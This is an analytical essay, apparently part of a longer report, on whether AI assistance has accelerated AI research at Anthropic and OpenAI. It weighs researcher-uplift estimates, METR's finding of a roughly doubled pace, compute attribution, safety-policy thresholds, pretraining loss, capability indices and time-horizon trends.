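The evidence on verbosity comes from METR's first trial, in which ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI and added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central estimate, which reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with high-stakes code, the uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1. However, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, so verbosity can't explain much of the later rise to 8 times unless newer models write far longer code for the same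 purpose. Kwa's impression is that they don't, but researchers who no longer have time to read the code may not notice it becoming bloated.

AI also makes it quick to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. At METR, people now build diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another, or redo a whole statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Kwa's formulas already include diminishing returns to extra code, but its value could fall faster than that. If people choose sensibly, its value still has a lower limit. AI rarely makes such jobs more than 25 times as fast, so they would only be worth doing if each hour they would take by hand were at least 4% as valuable as an hour spent on the core code people used to write manually.

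However, people don't always choose sensibly. Writing code with AI can be more fun than writing it by hand, and METR's first trial showed that developers can be wrong about whether AI saves them time. Kwa expects this kind of error to matter more as uplift grows.

Kwa concludes that coding agents give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 2.5, and that a figure below 2 is unlikely. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. He discounts the uplift to about 1.6 by assuming that AI writes code 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it has very little value. Neither assumption seems extreme, and the first assumes less verbosity than Kwa's central estimate. The code figures alone therefore don't establish an uplift of 2. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, Rush's figure would rise to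 about 1.8.

### How much of the research AI does

AI companies have recently begun to report how much of their research and development AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed this as one of three measures to help the public follow AI development. The journalist 杨 reports the company's first figures in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured kinds of work entirely on its own. About 30,000 AI agents were working at the company at the same time.

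The speedup depends on more than the share of work AI does. If AI took over 26% of the work completely and did nothing for the rest, people could spend all their time on the other 74%, and output would rise by a factor of about 1.35. In practice, having to supervise the work Claude leads reduces this gain, while AI help with much of the remaining work increases it.

The speed of the change is more useful for forecasting. If Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, a trend line fitted to models released before then includes almost no effect from AI-led research, though it may include some from AI that assisted people.

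OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change over the summer. Before June, AI agents across the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using agents daily, and that usage would cost an outside customer more than $600 a day.

An agent's workday can be worth much less than a person's. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. The number of experiments per researcher who ran any reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown considerably, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI. OpenAI expects that the overall pace of progress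 probably won't rise as fast as these measures.

### From uplift estimates to forecasts

The disagreement about uplift matters less to a forecaster than it first appears. The next table shows the overall speed-up that Greenblatt's formula gives for each of the main estimates, assuming that experiment compute is fixed and better methods supply half of growth. The last column shows how long it would take to reach a milestone that would take 24 months without help from AI.

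| Estimate | Researcher uplift | Overall speed-up | Months to milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR survey, lowest median for value | 1.4 | 1.10 | 22 |
| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55 | 1.14 | 21 |
| Kwa's formula with Rush's discount | 1.6 | 1.15 | 21 |
| METR survey, highest median for value | 2 | 1.23 | 19 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.33 | 18 |
| Anthropic staff poll | 4 | 1.57 | 15 |

The highest estimate of uplift is nearly three times the lowest, but using one instead of the other moves the milestone by only about seven months. The error in a trend extrapolation would be smaller still, because recent data already include some of AI's help. In METR's survey, reported uplift rises from 1.3 in March 2025 to 2 a year later and 2.5 the year after that. If those answers are accurate, then on the table's assumptions AI made progress about 16% faster on average during the first year and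 would make it about 28% faster during the second. Extrapolating from the first year would therefore underestimate the second year's progress by only about 10%.

An estimate of uplift is also evidence of how capable AI already is, and this can affect a forecast more than the faster pace does. Greenblatt wrote that strong evidence for a true uplift of 4 would cut the expected time until AI can fully automate coding from about four years to 1.3. Almost all of that change would come from concluding that AI was already closer to the milestone than Greenblatt had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress.

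These estimates all measure people's output, not how much that output improves the models. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic hasn't published how much of the recent improvement came from AI's help rather than from computing power, data and human research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's account a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. His objection applies to an intelligence explosion, but AI progress can exceed forecasts without one.

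The estimates are also out of date by the time anyone can use them. Most describe the first half of 2026, before Claude's share of the research at Anthropic reached 26%. In August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That judgment is compatible with every row of the table. In November, METR found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which is well above all of those estimates. Either uplift had risen far beyond the spring estimates by October, or something besides faster researchers contributed much of the gain.

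## The assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. The surveys and code counts measure how much the staff get done, but this finding measures how fast the models improve, so it bears directly on whether older trend lines are now too shallow. METR had to judge whether the pace had really changed, which the public can partly check, and how much of the change AI had caused, which the public can hardly check at all.

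### Access and redactions

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and its forecasts for a future model. But METR worked largely from data that the company supplied, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

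Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list what was missing: key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

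METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR saw a risk that criticising redactions could harm its future access to AI companies.

It is hard to say which result would have suited Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down during the assessment. Rapid progress may impress investors and supports Amodei's warning, but it also brings Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. METR doesn't seem to have been looking for the result it found. Mowshowitz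 notes that its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast.

### Comparing two slopes

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A set of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method also used to compare students who sat different exams. In its basic form, the method assumes that

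$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

*P* is a model's predicted score on a benchmark, *θ* (theta) is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The predicted score is 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of *θ*, *d* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. Models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, which it combines with Epoch AI's public data.

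The formula also shows why benchmarks measure capability less precisely as models master them. If *a* is 1, a one-point gain in capability raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on a benchmark that matches its ability, but only from 95% to 98% on one that it has nearly mastered. A small error in a near-perfect score therefore produces a large error in estimated capability. METR warns that models are reaching the top of more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks.

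METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Starting the comparison in March 2024 leaves out most of the slower period before reasoning models, so METR is unlikely to have simply rediscovered the acceleration that Epoch AI had found in 2024.

The confidence interval covers uncertainty within METR's main analysis. When METR analysed the same kind of data in other ways, its results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Its overall estimate, which also draws on the redacted evidence, is about 2, though METR said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. The table shows what each AECI result would mean, if the new pace held steady, for a forecaster who had extended the earlier trend and expected a milestone in 24 months.

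| AECI result | Pace compared with earlier trend | Months to milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 22 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| Bottom of main interval | 1.5 | 16 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 13 |
| Top of main interval | 2.8 | 9 |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 8 |

All of these results would make the old forecast too slow, but by anything from two months to 16.

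The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to interpret. METR offers two possible explanations for why the acceleration looks smaller when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores overstate their models' abilities and the Anthropic-only comparison is the better guide. Few scores connect Anthropic's internal benchmarks to the public ones, so there is little data for choosing between these explanations.

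Which number to use also depends on the forecast. The 1.9 matters most for predicting how good Anthropic's models will be next year. For predicting the best model from any company, 1.4 may be closer to the right adjustment, because some of Anthropic's acceleration may only help it catch up with rivals.

### One jump or a steeper line

Much of the rise on the AECI chart came from one model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it scored about eight points above Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Anthropic's progress may have sped up, or one unusually good model may have raised the scores once, after which progress would continue at its old pace.

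With so few models, the estimated slope depends heavily on where the second line begins. Anthropic tried several starting points in April. If the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times the earlier rate. If it began with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times the earlier rate, but that estimate is a poor basis for a forecast because it depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

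A single jump can look like a faster pace. Suppose progress stays at 15.5 points a year, except that one model halfway through the year adds five extra points that later models keep. If models arrive at regular intervals, a straight line fitted to that year alone will rise by 23 points a year, or about 1.5 times the old rate. If the new line has to start where the old one ended, the ratio is still about 1.4. So a jump the size of Mythos Preview's could produce estimates close to the lower ones in the table without any lasting acceleration.

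The next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, seemed to support this explanation. It was only about one point above the trend from before Mythos Preview, which was within the margin of error. But the Opus models are a separate line from Mythos, so Opus 4.7 could have stayed on its own line's trend while Anthropic's best models improved faster.

Later models are a better test of whether the pace has changed. If it has, the gap between new scores and the old trend should keep widening. After a one-time jump, new scores should instead run parallel to the old trend at a higher level, and the fitted slope should drift back down over time, because the same five points spread over two years would raise it by only half as much.

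Anthropic had given an estimate of about 1.7 in the system card (a published account of a model's tests) for a Claude Haiku model. METR had scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released, and adding them raised the estimate to about 1.9. A one-time jump would tend to lower the estimate, so the increase favours a steeper line. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still defend a one-time jump, but that the unreleased models rule it out.

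The assessment is still a judgement based on a handful of data points. Including unreleased models can also make progress look faster if their scores are dated by when the models were finished, while older scores are dated by when the models were released. At the old pace, scores rose about 2.6 points in two months, so dating a model two months earlier would account for about half of the five-point jump in the example.

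The difference between a one-time jump and a faster pace matters more the further ahead one forecasts. A one-time jump of five points would leave an old trend line permanently about four months behind. If the pace has risen to 1.9 times the old rate, the line will be nearly two years behind after two years, and the error will keep growing.

### What METR credits to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This matches the figure that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took from the assessment.

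Cotra, who wasn't part of the METR team and hasn't seen the unredacted version, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the attribution. The remaining argument works partly by elimination. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. That removes the most obvious rival explanation, since a company can often get a better model just by training a larger one. Other possible explanations remain, including hiring, compute for experiments, lucky discoveries and methods that happened to be ready to exploit.

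METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. This fits with Claude leading almost none of Anthropic's research as late as February 2026. AI-led research therefore can't have contributed much in the first months of the acceleration, though AI was already helping people write code. The 80% applies to the current pace, and AI's average share over the whole year since October 2025 would be lower.

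This acceleration also happened while people were still directing the work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". If METR is right, AI that still needs human direction can already make a trend line badly wrong.

METR says its estimate of the acceleration could be too low if AI is closer to automating research than it appears. The estimate could be too high if factors other than AI matter more than METR thinks, or if Anthropic happened to progress unusually slowly between March 2024 and October 2025. Such a slow period would make a return to normal look like an acceleration, and the 1.4 figure is some reason to take this possibility seriously.

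### The chips behind the extra experiments

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic sped up but disputes how much of the speedup was due to AI. Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not experiment compute, and a laboratory with faster researchers has reason to buy more experiment compute.

Economists would ask how much compute is worth buying. Using Greenblatt's formula from earlier, suppose Anthropic chooses its experiment compute *C* to get the most from

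$$V \times L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45} - pC$$

*L* is researcher uplift, *V* is the value of a unit of progress in methods, and *p* is the price of a unit of compute. Anthropic should keep buying until one more unit brings in only what it costs, which happens when

$$0.45 \times V \times \left(\frac{L}{C}\right)^{0.55} = p$$

If *V* and *p* stay the same, *L*/*C* must too. Doubling researcher uplift therefore makes it worthwhile to double experiment compute, and methods then improve twice as fast instead of 1.46 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied effects add, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%.

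Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, gives the result as 44% for AI, 36% for experiment compute and 20% unexplained.

The split assumes that the price of compute stays constant however much Anthropic buys, which Tadepalli concedes is probably false. More experiments require either new chips or chips taken from training and paying customers, and the best sources run out first. The table extends the calculation to cases where the price rises each time experiment compute doubles. The last column sets aside 20% of the acceleration for other causes, as Tadepalli does.

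| Rise in price per doubling of compute | Increase in experiment compute if uplift doubles | AI's share of the combined gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2x | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 1.7x | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 1.4x | 72% | 57% |
| 100% | 1.3x | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 1.2x | 81% | 64% |

The claim that AI's share is below half is fragile, because a price rise of only 15% per doubling would bring it back to half. The broader point is much more robust, because Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the price rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling (the last row of the table). Even then, the 80% is a share of the combined gain, with nothing set aside for other causes. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays under 75% even when the price quadruples.

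The exponent for labour also matters because, at a constant price, it equals AI's share of the combined gain. With an exponent of 0.7, which Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible, AI would account for 56% of the whole acceleration. Barlark reports that Tadepalli thinks the exponent should be lowered rather than raised, because companies appear to spend less on research staff than on experiment compute. If they spend on each in proportion to what it contributes, labour's share is below 55%.

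Perhaps Anthropic wanted more experiment compute and couldn't get it in time. For AI to account for 80% of the combined gain, the company would need to have made less than a third of the worthwhile adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since allocating chips is one of the main things AI companies do. The interviews lend some support to this view. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people could now try ten ideas and see what worked, and another described being held back only by ideas and compute, no longer by code. But researchers may equally be short of compute because Anthropic hasn't managed to supply enough.

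A rough calculation suggests that the full adjustment would require a very large increase in experiment compute. If AI and the extra experiments together raised overall progress to 1.7 times its earlier pace, and methods supply half of growth, methods must have improved about 2.4 times as fast. On Tadepalli's constant-price assumption, experiment compute would then have had to reach 2.4 times the level expected from its usual growth. You estimates that Anthropic's total spending on compute grows about fourfold a year, and that it reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If experiment compute usually grows at that rate too, it would have had to grow almost tenfold in a year. For that to happen, either total spending must have recently grown much faster than its average, or experiments must have taken a much larger share of the chips.

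Anthropic may have had the money for more compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the company's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and notes that more revenue pays for more compute. This growth also complicates the attribution, because a company with ten times the income might have bought more chips for experiments even if its researchers had been no faster.

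Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing how much compute went to experiments in each quarter. Compute allocation is one of the three measurements Anthropic proposed in September. Anthropic gave a snapshot of its own figures, but a single snapshot can't show whether the share going to experiments rose during the acceleration. METR had planned to check a different division, between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

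Part of the disagreement is about which effects to attribute to AI. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had given its researchers more to test, then without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra experiments, and it is fair to credit AI with both. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted this way. But researcher uplift should be calculated more narrowly, by crediting AI only with what its help would have achieved with the usual supply of chips.

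A 1.7-fold pace requires an uplift of nearly 5 if experiment compute only grows as usual, which is higher than any of the main estimates from the spring. The objection helps to explain this gap, because an uplift of 2.4 is enough if experiment compute kept up with researchers, and that is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5. The doubling would then be compatible with fairly ordinary gains per person. The gains could still have been larger, since uplift may have risen a lot since the spring. Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of about twelvefold uplift from internal models, which would suggest larger gains if they could be taken at face value.

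### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's pace of progress also has consequences under its safety policy, which sets a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice its fastest pace from before AI-assisted research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Based on her reading of METR's assessment, the company had already crossed the threshold.

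The word "plausibly" makes the second condition fairly easy to meet. METR's 80% clearly meets it, and even Tadepalli's 44% might, depending on whether extra experiment compute counts as a separate input or as a result of automation. The first condition is harder to judge, though an increase of 1.4 times would fall well short of it, as would the bottom of METR's main interval.

Anthropic's judgement that it hadn't reached a doubling appeared in a Risk Report published on 14 August and covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), its confidence in that rating was noticeably lower than before, because its best task-based tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished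 between models.

METR read a private version of the report that was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the result as about 2 rather than below 2.

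The criticism is fair. With uncertainty this large, there is no practical difference between 1.97 and 2, and a reader of the public version could easily have assumed that Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning.

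METR (2026) had raised a related problem in its May review of the February report. It objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation of research and missed the possibility that AI could speed research up substantially before then. It recommended publishing more leading indicators, which show a change while it is still building. A forecaster who waits for full automation before adjusting a trend line would also miss any earlier speedup.

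Anthropic's public position changed within days of METR's assessment. In the documents for its planned share sale, the company first warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced in an amendment to the share sale documents, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

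Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expectations for its research. The policy allows Anthropic to act on expectations, so its announcement doesn't confirm that progress had already doubled by October. The announcement also isn't independent of METR's finding, because METR used the company's data. But Anthropic knows what is in the redacted evidence, and in November it was no longer willing to forecast that its progress would stay below twice the old pace.

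## What training loss, time horizons and capability indices show

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled relies on data from one company, which redacted most of the best evidence. If AI is speeding up research in general, other measures should show it too. Pretraining loss at OpenAI began to fall much faster in 2026. But growth in time horizons and capability indices sped up mainly in 2024, when AI could do little research, and has shown no comparable speedup since.

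### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Language models predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate pretraining loss from these predictions. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take its natural logarithm, and average the results with the sign reversed:

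$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave each correct token. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. Pachocki puts GPT-4 at about 0.91 and says that a model at about 0.76, a seemingly small improvement, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

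In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model.

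The ratio depends on how one fits the lines. METR later gave a range of roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written news report with a human reviewer. But any ratio in that range would make a forecast based on the old rate badly wrong. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would take nearly three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, and less than five months at the new one.

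Some of the change could come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer fits 10% more text into each token, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a 10% higher loss, because the same total error is spread over fewer tokens. An uncorrected change would hide real progress around 2024 and make the old slope look too shallow. It wouldn't explain why loss fell so fast after February 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

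The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and has objected that newer models train on more code, which would make them look better than they are on a test made of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested something close to this by measuring the loss of 19 downloadable reasoning models on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material. The three losses were strongly correlated. This makes Ord's objection less likely to be right but doesn't rule it out, because none of that text was OpenAI's own code and OpenAI concedes that its sample is small.

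### A stall and then a catch-up

The most plausible rival explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining had been stuck. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas accumulated in the meantime, and then scaled up quickly with computing power it already had. gw isn't certain of this but considers it the default explanation and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

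The published losses fit this account. Mowshowitz notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and says that pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3.

A stall also inflates the ratio between the two slopes by lowering the first and raising the second. Averaging over the whole period avoids this. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of 0.91, and OpenAI had a model at about 0.76 by November 2026. The loss therefore fell by about 0.04 a year on average, which is roughly twice the slope before 2026 rather than seven times that slope. At the average rate, OpenAI would take about 18 months to get from 0.76 to 0.70.

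How unusual OpenAI's slopes are depends on how fast loss should fall. Suppose that ten times as much effective compute cuts loss by a tenth. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year in the later check of Bio Anchors, so a loss of 0.9 should fall by about 0.09 in the next year. OpenAI's old slope was only a quarter of that rate, and its new slope is 1.7 times that rate, so on these assumptions the slow years are more unusual than the fast one. If ten times the effective compute cut loss by only a twentieth, the old slope would be about half the expected rate and the new one more than three times it, and the fast year would be much harder to explain as catching up. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

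The timing also makes AI a less likely cause of the first drop. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs last three to four months, so a model released in March 2026 probably started training before the end of 2025, using methods researchers had chosen even earlier. Until June 2026, AI agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than people worked. They could have contributed much more to the models released in the autumn.

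OpenAI seems to expect the biggest effect to come later. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, takes this to mean advances that AI would help discover. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. There was no sign of a slowdown by November, since the unreleased model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, but a two-year backlog could easily last more than nine months.

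### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December Kaplan responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's losses. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the numbers can't be compared directly, but the slopes can, at least roughly. According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

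This supports the view that a stall exaggerated OpenAI's ratio. It also suggests that a stall doesn't fully explain the speedup, since Anthropic's loss seems to have started falling faster even though its pretraining hadn't stalled.

Whether these measures show progress speeding up may depend heavily on the newest models. The chart includes three that Anthropic hasn't released, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than those before it and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. But a large improvement in one model is weak evidence of a faster pace, as the debate over Mythos Preview showed.

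机器之心 also reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and many used far less. He said people tend to overestimate the figure. The low figure makes it only somewhat more likely that Anthropic's progress came from better methods, because a company can use little compute and still be increasing it quickly. The better evidence is METR's finding that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. If that finding is right and the faster fall in loss is real, Anthropic's pretraining methods must have been improving faster. The loss curve can't show whether AI or people came up with the improvements.

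### Why the capability indices did not bend

The large change in OpenAI's pretraining has not shown up as a break in the trend of its models' capabilities, though one would expect it to. METR researchers addressed this in a short note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's own index, the MCI, changes trend when OpenAI's loss does.

Loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives examples from Kaplan's article, which compares loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index.

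| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Lorica credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

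Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its loss and release date, and found that among models with the same loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year. Scores of the best downloadable models rose 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of progress (confidence interval 35% to 75%) needed no improvement in loss. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' models.

If it did hold, the index should have started rising much faster. If falling loss supplies half of an index's growth and that half becomes seven times as fast, the whole index rises four times as fast. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, so falling loss probably supplied much less than half of the growth, but even a share of one-tenth would have made the index rise 1.6 times as fast.

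The METR note proposes that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. The indices let models produce as much output as they find useful, so progress in this skill raises scores without changing loss. OpenAI may have relied on different mixtures of pretraining and better use of output at different times. For example, an index could rise 14 points a year for two years, with pretraining supplying one point in the first year and seven in the second, and better use of output supplying the rest. Pretraining's contribution would grow sevenfold, but the index would still rise in a straight line.

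In that example, progress in using output has to slow by almost half at just the right time. This could happen if a company moved researchers and chips from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, but it would be quite a coincidence if the two changes cancelled exactly. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports. There are also more ordinary possible explanations. The indices contain few models from 2026, they cover companies other than OpenAI, and it may take time to turn a better base model into a better product.

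Forecasters who extrapolated OpenAI's loss from 2022 to 2025 have so far greatly underpredicted its progress. Those who extrapolated a capability index from 2024 onwards have not yet had to revise their trend line because of that progress. Most people who forecast AI care more about capabilities than about loss.

### Time horizons

METR's March 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. Growth therefore rose from about 3.3-fold a year to about tenfold, making the trend line roughly twice as steep on METR's logarithmic scale.

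The older trend, a doubling every seven months, badly underpredicted progress. It would have taken the time horizon from about an hour in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026, but the best public models had reached up to 27 hours by then. The newer trend, a doubling every 3.6 months, would have overpredicted it at about 47 hours, although METR changed its tasks during that period, so one shouldn't make much of the difference.

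Most of the change in slope came before AI-led research, however. The March 2025 paper already mentioned that time horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, though only six data points supported this. With more models from 2024 and 2025, METR later estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The November 2026 figure is almost the same, so growth in time horizons, though very fast, doesn't seem to have sped up again during 2026.

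The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect how fast they double. An error that grows with the difficulty of the task would, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one such error, which would arise if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

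The newest models are also the hardest to measure, since they can do most of the tasks in METR's older set. METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 20% reduction equals a little over a month of progress, so errors of this size can't explain the difference between the old trend and the new one.

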